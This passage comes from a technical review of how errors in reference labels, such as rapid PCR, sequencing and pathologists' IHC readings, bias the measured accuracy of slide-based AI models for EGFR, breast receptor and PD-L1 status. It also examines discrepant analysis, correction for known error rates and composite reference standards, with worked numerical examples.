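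A less sensitive reference can also hide the errors of the test under study. *Real-world evidence of the intrinsic limitations of PCR-based EGFR mutation assay* reports a false-negative rate of up to 11.3% for another PCR test, cobas, with NGS as the reference. The same team had earlier found a rate of 8.1% with Sanger sequencing as the reference, although in a different study.

Errors in the reference can also make a test look less accurate than it is. In *Optimization of EGFR mutation detection by the fully-automated qPCR-based Idylla system*, Ilie, Butori and colleagues (2017) tested small punches from 55 lung tumours with Idylla and with pyrosequencing, their laboratory's accredited method. Idylla found mutations in three punches that were negative by pyrosequencing. Counting these as false positives gave Idylla a specificity of 85%. But pyrosequencing was probably wrong all three times,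 because Idylla had found the same mutations in larger sections of those tumours and antibodies against mutant EGFR stained the punches strongly.

Labels also depend on which variants count as positive. For slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, Campanella and colleagues ignored mutations outside exons 18 to 24 because those do not drive cancer. A team that counted every change in EGFR would label some tumours positive that they labelled negative. In *Dissecting AI-based mutation prediction in lung adenocarcinoma*, Dernbach, Kazdal and colleagues trained models on 2,356 samples from Heidelberg. They found that decisions about data preparation and modelling, including how to call variants, changed the accuracy of EGFR prediction by up to 7%. That figure is for all the decisions together, so the effect of variant calling alone may be smaller.

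### How often the rapid test and sequencing disagree

With MSK-IMPACT as the reference, the rapid test had a sensitivity of 91.8%, a specificity of 99.3%, a PPV of 98.8% and an NPV of 95.4% in the 1,685 patients. These percentages imply that sequencing found a mutation in about 621 tumours. The rapid test detected about 570 of these and missed 51. About seven other tumours were positive by the rapid test but negative by sequencing.

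Suppose a model matched sequencing perfectly but investigators scored it against the rapid test. It would be positive for 570 of the 577 tumours with a positive rapid test, a sensitivity of 98.8%, and negative for 1,057 of the 1,108 with a negative rapid test, a specificity of 95.4%. These equal the rapid test's PPV and NPV, as in the earlier formulas for a perfect model. If the model gave only yes-or-no results, its AUROC would be the average of sensitivity and specificity, or about 0.97.

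The rapid test's performance varies between hospitals, and even within one. *Rapid EGFR mutation detection using the Idylla platform* (Momeni-Boroujeni, Salazar and colleagues, 2021), an earlier comparison at Memorial Sloan Kettering, had both Idylla and sequencing results for 799 samples. Idylla's sensitivity was 94.7% with automatic reading and 97.6% when staff also reviewed the raw signals. Before that review, the two tests disagreed on 11 samples. Sequencing had missed some of the mutations and Idylla had missed others, mostly in samples with little tumour or little DNA.

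Behnke and colleagues compared Idylla with the method each of 16 European laboratories normally used. Most used NGS, but others used Sanger sequencing or tests that, like Idylla, detect a predefined list of variants. Of 1,474 samples, 1,418 had a result from both tests. Positive agreement was 87.4% and negative agreement was 99.2%.

| | Memorial Sloan Kettering | FACILITATE |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison method | One sequencing panel | Varied local methods |
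| Positive on both tests | About 570 | 159 |
| Positive on the comparison method only | About 51 | 23 |
| Positive on the rapid test only | About 7 | 10 |
| Conflicts among tumours positive on either test | 9% | 17% |
| Perfect copy of the comparison method, scored against the rapid test: sensitivity, specificity | 98.8%, 95.4% | 94.1%, 98.2% |
| AUROC of that copy | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The copy's sensitivity is lower in FACILITATE partly because the local method detected a mutation in only 13% of the tumours there, compared with 37% in New York.

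Of the 23 tumours that were positive only by the local method, 13 had mutations that Idylla is not designed to detect. Excluding these 13 raises positive agreement to 94.1%. That is a fair measure of how well Idylla detects the mutations it targets, but a dataset labelled by Idylla would still record the 13 tumours as negative.

All 13 off-list mutations came from laboratories that used sequencing. Laboratories that used another test, which looks only for listed variants, supplied 426 of the 1,474 samples and reported none. If off-list mutations had been equally common and equally detectable everywhere, the chance of that result would be only about 1%. Two tests with similar lists can therefore agree on a tumour's label when both are wrong.

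The other conflicts mostly involved samples with little DNA or few mutant cells. In two, the local method had found the mutation in only 3% or 4% of the DNA, below Idylla's detection limit. In another, the mutation made up 0.4% of the DNA left in the cartridge, so the section that Idylla tested contained almost no mutant DNA.

The local methods made mistakes too. Behnke and colleagues used a third method to check nine of the ten tumours that tested positive only with Idylla. It agreed with Idylla in three and the local method in five, and was inconclusive in one. Doctors tended to submit large samples with plenty of tumour cells, so the study probably understates how often the tests disagree in routine practice.

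### EAGLE's accuracy

Campanella and colleagues trained EAGLE to predict EGFR mutations, starting from Prov-GigaPath, a public foundation model, and fine-tuning the whole network. They used 5,174 slides from 4,867 patients. Each label came from MSK-IMPACT sequencing of the same tissue block as the slide, which limits conflicts caused by sampling different parts of a tumour.

| Test set | Slides | AUROC |
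|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | 1,742 | 0.847 |
| All external sets | 1,484 | 0.870 |
| Mount Sinai, New York, on three scanners | 241 to 294 per scanner | 0.870 to 0.884 |
| Gothenburg, Sweden | 95 | 0.772 |
| Munich, Germany | 76 | 0.808 |
| The Cancer Genome Atlas | 519 | 0.860 |
| Prospective silent trial | 197 | 0.890 |

The external total includes many Mount Sinai slides three times, once per scanner, and most of Munich's 41 samples twice, so the 0.870 result comes from fewer patients than slides.

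In the silent trial, EAGLE analysed new cases as they arrived between May and August 2024, but doctors did not use its results. It scored 0.890 in an analysis that included only primary tumours. In the internal set, EAGLE had already scored 0.90 on primary tumours and 0.75 on metastases, so the trial score does not show that the model did better on new patients.

Errors in the rapid test cannot explain EAGLE's AUROC near 0.85, because sequencing supplied the labels for all its published scores. Even if the rapid test had supplied them, a perfect model would have scored about 0.97. Assuming independent errors, EAGLE's internal score would have fallen only from 0.847 to about 0.83.

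Random errors in the sequencing labels are not a plausible explanation either. For a perfect model to score 0.847, the labels' PPV and NPV would have to add up to about 1.69. If every positive label were right, 31% of the tumours labelled negative would have to carry a mutation. By comparison, sequencing found a mutation in fewer than 5% of the tumours that tested negative on the rapid test.

EAGLE's results also suggest that most of its errors come from the model rather than the labels. The same assay labelled the hospital's primary tumours and metastases, yet EAGLE's scores on the two groups differed by 0.15. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, removing the slides with the most severe artefacts raised the AUROC from 0.860 to 0.918. When EAGLE wrongly predicted an EGFR mutation in the silent trial, sequencing had found a change in a related growth gene, such as ERBB2, MET or ROS1. Tumours with those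 changes may look similar to EGFR-mutated tumours under the microscope.

But some samples are hard for both the model and the laboratory. One slide in the trial was mostly blood with almost no tumour. Sequencing found an EGFR mutation in less than 5% of the DNA, and EAGLE gave the slide a score of 0.43, which the paper counts as a false negative. If the block had contained slightly less tumour, sequencing might have missed the mutation too, and EAGLE's low score would have counted as correct.

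### Testing the assisted workflow

EAGLE is proposed as a way to reduce the number of rapid tests, which use up tissue that sequencing may need. Tumours that score below a lower cut-off count as negative and those that score above an upper cut-off count as positive, without a rapid test. Tumours in between have the rapid test as usual. All patients still need sequencing, partly because EAGLE does not identify the type of mutation.

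The researchers chose three pairs of cut-offs using data from earlier patients and applied them unchanged in the silent trial. The last row gives the benchmark, which is the rapid test's results in the 1,685 patients.

| Lower and upper cut-offs | NPV | PPV | Rapid tests avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 and 0.999 | 97.1% | 100% | 18% |
| 0.023 and 0.997 | 97.0% | 98.4% | 37% |
| 0.038 and 0.995 | 96.3% | 98.4% | 43% |
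| Rapid test alone | 95.4% | 98.8% | None |

Scoring both workflows against sequencing is informative because neither workflow supplies the labels. If the rapid test had supplied them, any disagreement between EAGLE and the rapid test would have counted as an error for the assisted workflow, even when EAGLE had correctly flagged a mutation that the rapid test is not designed to detect. With sequencing as the reference, that result counts as correct.

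The comparison is still slightly uneven. EAGLE was trained on MSK-IMPACT labels, so it may share some of that panel's systematic errors. The benchmark also came from a larger group of patients that was not limited to primary tumours, and a difference between the groups in the share of mutated tumours could make either workflow look better.

Campanella and colleagues call the assisted workflow noninferior to the rapid test, but 197 patients are too few to rule out a modest loss. With the cut-offs that avoided 43% of tests, the 95% interval for NPV ran from 93.0% to 99.2%, which includes values below the benchmark. (The paper prints the same intervals for PPV as for NPV, evidently by mistake.)

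The trial also did not establish whether the workflow would help patients. The comparison included only tumours with a sequencing result, so it provides little evidence about patients with too little tissue to sequence, who might gain most from a prediction based on a slide. Because doctors did not act on EAGLE's output, the trial could not show whether fewer rapid tests would reduce failed sequencing runs or improve treatment.

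### Labels, ancestry and tissue at other hospitals

Label methods are hard to compare with few patients. In *Classification and Mutation Prediction from Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Histopathology Images*, Coudray, Ocampo and colleagues (2018) tested an EGFR model on 63 slides from New York University. The AUROC was 0.750 on the 22 slides with sequencing labels and 0.659 on the 41 with IHC labels. The IHC antibodies recognize only the two most common mutations, and a lower AUROC would be expected if IHC missed others, but the confidence intervals (0.50 to 0.97 for sequencing and 0.49 to 0.83 for IHC) overlap almost completely.

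Park and colleagues had far more slides, with labels from six sequencing panels and three PCR kits. Their model scored 0.905 on one test set and 0.860 on another. On the first set, it detected exon 20 insertions less well than L858R (0.854 against 0.931). This could happen if PCR had labelled some tumours with these insertions as negative in the training data. On the second set, however, it detected the insertions better than L858R (0.937 against 0.862). The two sets contained only 21 and 10 of these insertions, so we can infer little about the labels from either result.

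In *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026) tested EAGLE on 1,759 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, where it scored 0.83, and on 339 patients in a European study, where it scored 0.81. Both cohorts had labels from broad sequencing panels, so a switch from sequencing to rapid PCR cannot explain the slightly lower scores.

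At Dana-Farber, exon 19 deletions and L858R made up only 242 of the 432 positives (56%), well below the usual 90%, and many of the rest were rarer or double mutations. Counting only the two common types as positive could therefore have changed the labels of up to 190 tumours. However, EAGLE's scores did not differ significantly between mutation types (P = 0.68), so there is no sign that the unusual mix lowered its AUROC.

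The larger differences were between groups of patients within Dana-Farber. EAGLE scored 0.68 (interval 0.55 to 0.78) in about 95 Asian patients, 60 of whom had a mutation, and 0.66 on 100 samples from the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The hospital used the same sequencing programme for all these patients, and random label errors would have to be implausibly common to explain such drops. If EAGLE had performed as well in Asian patients as in the whole cohort, and every positive label was right, about 45% of the Asian patients' negative labels would have to be wrong.

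The higher mutation rate in Asian patients does not explain the drop either. When Rakaee and colleagues drew samples with equal mutation rates from each group, the AUROC was still 0.67 in Asian patients and 0.83 in European patients, although the intervals overlapped.

It is less clear that ancestry itself is the cause. The study reports results by ancestry and by tissue site separately, so Asian patients may have had more of the sample types on which EAGLE performs poorly. Park and colleagues' first test set shows how this could happen. The AUROC was 0.801 for Korean slides and 0.882 for American ones, even though more than 70% of the training slides came from Korea and China. The Korean slides included more biopsies, and the model's AUROC was 0.804 on biopsies, compared with 0.912 on surgical specimens.

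Rakaee and colleagues also simulated the assisted workflow at Dana-Farber, with cut-offs of 0.03 and 0.95. The workflow avoided 57% of rapid tests with an NPV of 95%, about the same as the rapid test's NPV in New York. But it missed 16% of the mutated tumours (a sensitivity of 84%), twice the share that the rapid test missed in New York. The NPVs were still similar because mutations were rarer at Dana-Farber, in 25% of patients compared with 37% in New York. The rapid test would have had an NPV of about 97% at Dana-Farber if its sensitivity and specificity were the same as in New York.

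## Re-examining the cases where model and label disagree

An EGFR label comes from a DNA test, but labels for the main receptors in breast cancer depend on a pathologist's reading of a stained slide. When a model disagrees with such a label, investigators can have the slide read again. Several teams have done this and overturned many of the disputed labels. A second reading can correct a patient's record, but rereading only the disputed slides can make the model look more accurate than it is.

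### How pathologists grade the stains

Three proteins guide most treatment decisions in breast cancer. The oestrogen receptor (ER) and progesterone receptor (PR) respond to hormones, and tumours that have them may respond to hormone-blocking drugs. HER2, a growth receptor on the cell surface, is the target of drugs such as trastuzumab. Laboratories test for all three with IHC.

For ER and PR, the pathologist estimates the percentage of tumour nuclei that stain. US guidelines count 1% or more as positive, and *Augmented interpretation of HER2, ER, and PR in breast cancer* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) calls tumours with 1% to 10% "low positive". The Dutch threshold is 10%, according to *Real-world data on discordance between estrogen, progesterone, and HER2 receptor expression* (Berghuis, van Deurzen and colleagues, 2019). A tumour with 5% stained nuclei is therefore positive in the US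 but negative in the Netherlands.

HER2 scores also take account of how strong the stain is and whether it surrounds the whole cell. These are the rules that De Jesus and Rosa (2019), in *Suboptimal concordance in testing and retesting results of triple-negative breast carcinoma cases*, applied:

| Score | Staining of the cell membrane | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3+ | Intense and complete, in more than 10% of tumour cells | Positive |
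| 2+ | Incomplete or weak to moderate, in more than 10%; or intense and complete, in 10% or fewer | Equivocal |
| 1+ | Faint and incomplete, in more than 10% | Negative |
| 0 | None, or faint and incomplete in 10% or fewer | Negative |

Equivocal tumours go on to in situ hybridization (ISH), which makes copies of the HER2 gene visible for counting. The distinction between 0 and 1+ did not affect treatment until the arrival of trastuzumab deruxtecan, a drug that works in "HER2-low" tumours, which score 1+, or 2+ without extra gene copies. In *Weakly-supervised deep learning models enable HER2-low prediction from H&E stained slides*, models were worse at telling negative tumours from HER2-low ones than at telling either from tumours with high HER2. The paper suggests that unreliable labels may be part of the reason, although the tumours may also look alike.

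PD-L1 is a protein that shields tumours from immune attack, and a positive stain helps doctors choose patients for checkpoint inhibitors. Laboratories stain for it with several different antibodies, which can give different results. In *Deep learning-based image analysis predicts PD-L1 status from H&E-stained histopathology images*, Shamai, Livne and colleagues (2022) cite earlier studies in which agreement between pathologists was modest (kappa 0.54 to 0.63).

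### Disagreement between readers and laboratories

Jung and colleagues had three pathologists from different hospitals read the same 201 breast cancers. All three agreed on ER in 93.0% of cases and on PR in 84.6%, but on HER2 in only 49.3%. Their HER2 scores were unanimous for 73.5% of the tumours that most of them scored 3+, compared with 26.5% of those that most scored 1+. *Automated HER2 Scoring with Uncertainty Quantification Using Lensfree Holography and Deep Learning* used small tissue cores instead of whole slides, and its three pathologists agreed on HER2 more often, in 75.9% of cases.

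HER2 results conflict much less when the only choices are positive and negative. Berghuis and colleagues compared needle biopsies with the tumours that surgeons later removed from the same Dutch patients. HER2 status differed in 6 of 707 patients (0.8%), ER in 31 of 684 (4.5%) and PR in 135 of 890 (15.2%). All three rates were lower in patients who had no drug treatment before surgery. Most patients in the registry had each test only once, so those tested twice may not be typical.

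Laboratories also disagree. The Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida retested 86 tumours that other laboratories had classified as triple-negative (negative for ER, PR and HER2). De Jesus and Rosa report that 12 (14%) tested positive for ER, PR or both. Most of these tumours had few stained cells, and ten of the 13 changed results would have stayed negative under the Dutch threshold. Treatment changed for only two patients. The study included only tumours that other laboratories had called negative, so it could not measure how often positive results were wrong.

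Software has trouble with the same tumours. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) Based Algorithm for Accurate Estrogen Receptor (ER)*, an algorithm missed 7 ER-positive and 18 PR-positive cases, most of which were low positive. It also found 2 ER-positive cases that every pathologist had missed.

In *Relevance of deep learning to facilitate the diagnosis of HER2 status*, Vandenberghe, Scott and colleagues (2017) cite estimates that 18% of positive HER2 diagnoses and 4% of negative ones are wrong. If a test set's labels had those error rates, a perfect model would have a measured sensitivity of 82% and a measured AUROC of 0.89.

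### Second readings of disputed cases

Vandenberghe and colleagues at the drug company AstraZeneca trained a network to grade individual cells on HER2-stained slides, then applied the guideline's percentages to get a result for each tumour. The model agreed with a pathologist on 59 of 71 tumours (83%). In nine of the other 12, the pathologist had called the tumour equivocal and the model had not.

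Two experienced readers scored the 12 disputed slides and another 12 on which the model and the pathologist had agreed. They read each slide twice, several days apart, without knowing the model's or the pathologist's result. Their combined result matched the original pathologist's on 11 of the 12 agreed slides but on only 4 of the 12 disputed ones.

Disagreement with the model was therefore a good sign that a label was doubtful. It did not prove the model right, because there were three possible results and the readers could reject the pathologist's without accepting the model's. The readers attributed most of the conflicts to uneven staining, often caused by technical artefacts or poor tissue. Some of the changes may have arisen because the readers used scanned images and the original pathologist had used a microscope.

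The one changed label among the agreed slides could represent many more wrong labels. The team chose four agreed slides from each category, but the published percentages imply that the model and the pathologist agreed on about 41 negative, 8 equivocal and 10 positive tumours. If each set of four was a random sample, one changed label would represent about ten errors among the negative tumours, or two to three among the equivocal or positive tumours. The eight changed labels among the disputed slides could therefore be fewer than half of all the wrong labels.

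Shamai and colleagues' model predicts PD-L1 from H&E slides, so its predictions can differ from the label because the PD-L1 stain failed or because a pathologist misread it. A model that reads the IHC slide itself would probably make the same error as the label when the stain fails.

One pathologist labelled tissue from 3,376 patients in British Columbia and 275 in the MA31 clinical trial. The team trained the model on most of the first group and tested it on the remaining 860 patients. Eight of these had a positive label but a model score that made a positive result very unlikely. A second pathologist re-read their samples mixed in with those of 100 randomly chosen patients, without knowing which were which. The second reading was positive for four of the eight and negative for three, and the last sample had no tumour to assess.

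In the MA31 group, the second pathologist re-read every case without seeing the first reading. This design is stronger because it also checks the cases where model and label agree. The two pathologists agreed on 265 of the 275 patients (kappa 0.77). The second pathologist rejected four of the first pathologist's 23 positive labels. The model had flagged two of the 23 as doubtful, and both were among the four rejected, which would happen by chance only about 2.4% of the time. The model did not flag the other two. The team had no flag for doubtful negative labels, so it could not have found the six patients whom only the second pathologist called positive.

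The team then recalculated the AUROC without the patients whose labels were disputed. It did the same for PD-1, the protein on immune cells that PD-L1 binds to.

| Test set | Patients removed | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD-L1, British Columbia | 4 of 860 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| PD-L1, MA31 | 10 of 268 | 0.886 | 0.919 |
| PD-1, British Columbia | 2 of 877 | 0.825 | 0.875 |

In British Columbia, the team removed only patients who had lowered the model's AUROC, so the AUROC was bound to rise. Shamai and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias in the PD-L1 result. The effect was largest for PD-1, where removing two patients raised the AUROC by 0.05 because only about 29 had a positive label. In MA31, the choice of patients to remove did not depend on the model's output, but it still excluded difficult cases. The FDA warns that excluding such cases makes estimates of a test's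 performance in use overly optimistic.

*Clinical utility of receptor status prediction in breast cancer and misdiagnosis identification* (Shamai, Schley and colleagues, 2024) used H&E slides from 7,950 patients to predict ER, PR and HER2 status. The team restained and reassessed samples that the model had flagged as possible false negatives and found 31 wrong results. Restaining is a better check than rereading the same slide because it can reveal a failed stain. The abstract does not state whether the reviewers were blinded or whether the team restained any unflagged samples. The 31 cases show that the model can find real errors, but they are not enough to estimate how common such errors are or how accurate the model is.

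A second review is less useful if the reviewer has weaker evidence than the original label was based on. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, a pathologist re-read 22 slides on which the model had missed cancer, mixed with 12 others to hide their status. The pathologist gave 16 of the 22 an uncertain diagnosis and asked for IHC. The original labels drew on IHC, while the reviewer had only the H&E slide. The review therefore shows that these cases were hard to diagnose from H&E alone, but it does not show that their labels were wrong.

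In the study by Jung and colleagues, three pathologists first read the 201 cases alone. Each then re-read only the slides on which their own result differed from the model's, this time with the model's result on the screen. The pathologists changed their reading to match the model in 166 of these 304 re-readings (55%).

| Receptor | All three agreed at first | All three agreed after revisits |
|---|---|---|
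| HER2 | 49.3% | 74.1% |
| ER | 93.0% | 96.5% |
| PR | 84.6% | 91.5% |

The gain for ER could be due to chance (P = 0.096). The gain for HER2 is large, but it shows that the pathologists became more consistent, not that they became more accurate. Three readers who move towards the same suggestion will tend to agree with one another even if it is wrong. The model tended to give lower HER2 scores than the pathologists, and the number of tumours with a majority score of 3+ fell from 49 to 38 after the revisits. Too few patients had ISH results to show which set of scores was better.

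The pathologists adopted the model's result more often when their two colleagues had already agreed with it. A pathologist who had been the only one to disagree with the model adopted its result in 54 of 80 revisits. When all three had disagreed with it, they adopted its result in only 30 of 102 revisits. In ten cases, all three rejected it, and some of its mistakes were obvious, such as classifying ink at the edge of the tissue as stained tumour. Even so, using the revised readings as labels to score this model would partly compare it with its own output.

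Researchers can check disagreements against patients' outcomes, which do not depend on another reading. VJOncology's *Histomorphology vs molecular biomarker discordances in precision oncology* (2026) summarizes work that Gil Shamai presented on disagreements between standard tests and H&E models in six cancer types. Shamai concluded from randomized trial data that the disagreements reflected real differences in tumour biology rather than model error, and that the models improved predictions of who would benefit from treatment. Better predictions could help doctors, but they would not mean that the standard tests were wrong, because a tumour can have a receptor and still behave like one that lacks it.

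### Why retesting only the disagreements misleads

Discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution, means retesting only the cases where a new test and the reference disagree, then recalculating accuracy with the corrected labels. The method is familiar from infection testing, where *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test for Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis* reports a sensitivity of 100% for urine samples after DNA sequencing resolved the disagreements. It can correct labels in both directions, but it assumes that the model and the reference are both right whenever they agree.

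In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the reference misses nine of the 150 positives and labels 17 of the 850 negatives as positive. Suppose the model's true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

If the model's errors are independent of the reference's, the model's measured sensitivity is 81.4%. A perfect retest of the cases where model and label disagree would correct about eight of the reference's nine missed positives and 15 of its 17 false positives. This would raise measured sensitivity to 90.6%, very close to the true value.

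The result is worse if the model and the reference make some of the same mistakes, as they might when both depend on the same poor tissue. Suppose the model's true sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, but it misses five of the nine positives that the reference missed and flags nine of the reference's 17 false positives.

| Result | Patients | Truly positive | Truly negative | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
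| Positive on both | 140 | 131 | 9 | No |
| Positive on the model only | 80 | 4 | 76 | Yes |
| Positive on the reference only | 18 | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| Negative on both | 762 | 5 | 757 | No |

Before retesting, the model flags 140 of the 158 patients with a positive label, a sensitivity of 88.6%. The retest adds four positives that the model had found and removes eight false-positive labels from patients the model had correctly called negative. Measured sensitivity rises to 144 of 154, or 93.5%, which is above the model's true sensitivity. This is because the model and the label are both wrong for 14 patients, and nobody retested the two groups where they agree. Five of these patients are missed positives who are left out of the sensitivity calculation, and nine are false positives who are still counted as correct detections.

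| Model's errors | True sensitivity | Measured before retest | Measured after retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the reference's | 90% | 81.4% | 90.6% |
| Partly shared | 90% | 88.6% | 93.5% |
| Identical to the reference's | 94% | 100% | 100% |

Retesting brought the estimate closer to the truth in the first row and moved it further away in the second. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) make the same point more generally in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*: discrepant analysis always gives a higher sensitivity and specificity than the original comparison, but either set of figures may be nearer the truth. Investigators cannot tell which is nearer without knowing how many errors the two tests share.

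The FDA advises companies not to report accuracy figures revised in this way. Retesting only the conflicting cases can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so even settling each conflict by coin toss would improve the apparent result. In the example with shared errors, the model and the reference agree on 90.2% of patients. Coin tosses would settle about half of the 98 conflicts in the model's favor and raise agreement to about 95%.

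In the agency's example, the two tests disagree on nine of 220 people, and the original comparison puts the new test's sensitivity at 90.9%. A perfect retest of those nine people shows that the new test was right about eight of them, and correcting the labels raises its apparent sensitivity to 97.8%. The corrected figure is further than the original from the true sensitivity of 86.3%, because both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people on whom they agreed.

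Retesting disputed cases is still worthwhile for the patients' sake, as the 31 wrong receptor results found by Shamai's team show. But using such corrections to recalculate the model's accuracy is a mistake. Echle and colleagues did not do this in their 2022 study of mismatch repair, but they reviewed only slides that the model had misclassified, so they too missed any errors that the model and the label shared.

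### Retesting a sample of the agreements

The remedy is to retest a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements, then weight the results so that each sampled patient represents the others in the same group. In the example with shared errors, investigators might retest all 98 disagreements, a third of the patients who were positive on both tests and a fifth of those who were negative on both. On average they would find:

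| Result | Patients | Retested | Positive on retest | Estimated positives in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive on both | 140 | 47 | 44 | 131 |
| Positive on the model only | 80 | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| Positive on the reference only | 18 | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| Negative on both | 762 | 152 | 1 | 5 |

The estimates add up to 150 positive patients, of whom the model flagged 135, so its estimated sensitivity is the correct 90%. This takes 297 retests instead of 1,000.

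The last row is the weak point because one patient found on retest represents five. About a third of such samples would contain none of the five missed positives, and the estimate would then be about 93%. If the sample contained two, the estimate would be about 87%. A study that needs a precise estimate of sensitivity must therefore retest many patients who were negative on both tests. It could sample more heavily where shared errors are likely, such as among slides with little tumour, as long as the weights reflect each patient's chance of selection.

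Hawkins and colleagues give formulas for the margin of error and apply them to 3,000 invented specimens. The new test has a sensitivity of 90% when measured against an imperfect reference. Retesting 200 random specimens from each of the four groups gives an estimate of 95.6%, plus or minus 1.4 points. By their figures, correcting only the disagreements would have given 98.6%. The 800 retests provide as much information as comparing the new test with a perfect one on about 1,450 specimens.

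The people doing the retest should not know the model's result, the original label or whether the two agreed. A reader who knows that a slide is in dispute may look harder for a reason to change the label, and one who can see the model's answer may be more inclined to agree with it. Mixing disputed and agreed slides, as in the HER2 and PD-L1 studies, helps to prevent both biases. In the British Columbia test set, the 100 random patients could also have been used to estimate how often the label was wrong when the model agreed with it, but the recalculated AUROC accounted only for the flagged cases.

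The retest must also be more accurate than the original label. The FDA accepts this method only if the retest is itself a reference standard. A second pathologist reading the same uneven stain may repeat the first one's mistake, and weighting cannot correct that. For HER2, ISH provides different evidence because it counts gene copies. For ER and PR, a new stain from a well-preserved part of the tumour would at least rule out a failed first stain.

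A team that can retest only the samples where results disagree can still publish the retest results. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports the test's accuracy from the original comparison and describes the follow-up of conflicting samples separately, without adjusting the accuracy figures.

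## Estimating and reporting accuracy without a perfect reference

A useful retest requires spare tissue and a better test than the original. Investigators who lack either can still estimate a model's true accuracy from the results they have, but every method relies on assumptions in place of the missing retest results.

### Correcting for known error rates

Investigators who know the reference's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the model's true accuracy by rearranging the formulas for measured accuracy and applying them to the two-by-two table of model results against labels. They must assume that the model's errors are independent of the reference's.

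Take any group of *u* unstable and *s* stable tumours. A reference with sensitivity *a* and specificity *b* will label *a* × *u* + (1 − *b*) × *s* of them unstable. Subtracting (1 − *b*) times the size of the group leaves (*a* + *b* − 1) × *u*, a fixed multiple of the number that are truly unstable. Doing this for the tumours the model flagged and for all tumours, then dividing the first result by the second, gives the share of unstable tumours that the model flagged:

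corrected sensitivity = [both − (1 − *b*) × flagged] / [labelled − (1 − *b*) × total]

Here "both" is the number of tumours that the model flagged and the reference labelled unstable. The corrected sensitivity depends on the reference's specificity but not on its sensitivity. The same steps for negative results give the corrected specificity, with *a* in place of *b*.

In the earlier example of 1,000 tumours, the reference had a specificity of 98%, and one model had a true sensitivity of 96% and a true specificity of 90%. The next table shows what happens when investigators assume the wrong specificity for the reference.

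| Assumed specificity of the reference | Corrected sensitivity, 15% unstable | Corrected sensitivity, 5% unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no correction) | 87% | 71% |
| 99% | 91% | 81% |
| 98% (the true value) | 96% | 96% |
| 97% | 102% | 119% |

An error of one percentage point in the specificity can produce an impossible sensitivity above 100%. Few laboratories know their specificity that precisely. If a laboratory checked 300 stable tumours and found six mislabelled, it would estimate its specificity at 98%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 96% to 99%.

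MSIntuit's results on one scanner show the same problem. The model flagged 327 of 537 tumours, including 81 of the 83 labelled unstable. If the French labels had a specificity of 98%, the model's corrected sensitivity would be 103%, which is impossible. The formula gives a possible value only if the specificity was at least about 99%. At 98%, at least four of the 210 tumours that MSIntuit ruled out should have been labelled unstable, but only two were. The labels' specificity may have been higher than 98%, the model may have made some of the same errors, or the low count may be due to chance. Chance would produce a count of two or fewer up to about one time in five.

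When the model and the reference make some of the same mistakes, correcting for the reference's errors can give a less accurate estimate than making no correction. In the earlier example of shared errors, the model's true sensitivity was 90% and its measured sensitivity was 88.6%. Correcting the measured figure with the reference's true error rates gives 98.3%.

The FDA accepts estimates based on known error rates only in rare circumstances, such as when earlier studies have established the comparison test's accuracy against a reference standard in similar patients. Error rates measured on surgical specimens at an expert centre would not meet that condition for biopsies at a general hospital.

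### Combining tests by a fixed rule

A composite reference standard combines the results of two or more tests using a rule set in advance. *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of trichomoniasis, a parasitic infection. Investigators believed that culture missed some cases, so they counted a patient as infected if either culture or microscopy was positive.

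With two tests, the label can be positive if either test is positive or only if both are. An "either positive" reference misses a case only when both tests miss it, but it includes every false positive from either test. A "both positive" reference includes a false positive only when both tests give one, but it misses every case that either test misses. The table applies each rule to two tests that each have a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 98%, assuming their errors are independent.

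| Reference | Sensitivity | Specificity | Perfect model's measured sensitivity and specificity, 15% unstable | Measured sensitivity, 5% unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 94% | 98% | 89%, 99% | 71% |
| Either positive | 99.6% | 96% | 82%, 99.9% | 57% |
| Both positive | 88% | 99.96% | 99.7%, 98% | 99% |

For a rare condition, adding a second test under the "either positive" rule makes measured sensitivity less accurate, because false positives in the reference standard cause most of the error. The "both positive" rule almost removes that bias but slightly lowers measured specificity.

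Laboratory errors are more common in some types of tumour than in others. Requiring both IHC and PCR to be positive would exclude most tumours that have lost only MSH6 and have stable microsatellites, as well as those with a non-working protein that still stains. A model's sensitivity against that reference would describe only typical cases. In the Semmelweis series of 543 colorectal cancers, requiring both tests to be positive gives 65 positive labels, while requiring only one gives 163.

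The choice of reference also depends on what the label is for. Naaktgeboren and colleagues say a composite should identify patients who would benefit from treatment. The College of American Pathologists' advice to count definite evidence from either test follows the same reasoning, although such a reference makes a good model look less sensitive.

A second test adds information only if it reveals the first one's errors. Naaktgeboren and colleagues recommend tests that measure different biological aspects of the disease, read by people who do not know the other result. IHC and PCR meet the first condition, but both will be wrong if someone has swapped the tissue blocks. Under the "either positive" rule, adding more tests eventually makes the labels less accurate. In the 15% example, a third test like the other two would find almost no new cases but would raise false positives from 34 to 50.

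A composite also does not remove all the effects of errors that the model shares with one of the tests. The formulas of Subtil and colleagues show that the "both positive" rule nearly eliminates the effect of shared false positives, because the second test is negative for most of them. But if PCR and the model both miss a tumour, the label is negative whatever IHC finds, and the model's miss is counted as correct.

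The rule must apply to every patient, but not every patient needs every test. Under an "either positive" rule, a laboratory can skip PCR when IHC shows a loss, because PCR could not change the label. Patients with normal staining all need PCR. The French MSIntuit study ran PCR on only 33 selected patients, so it did not use a composite reference. Naaktgeboren and colleagues also ask investigators to report the model's results for each combination of test results, so that readers can apply a different rule.

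### Latent class models

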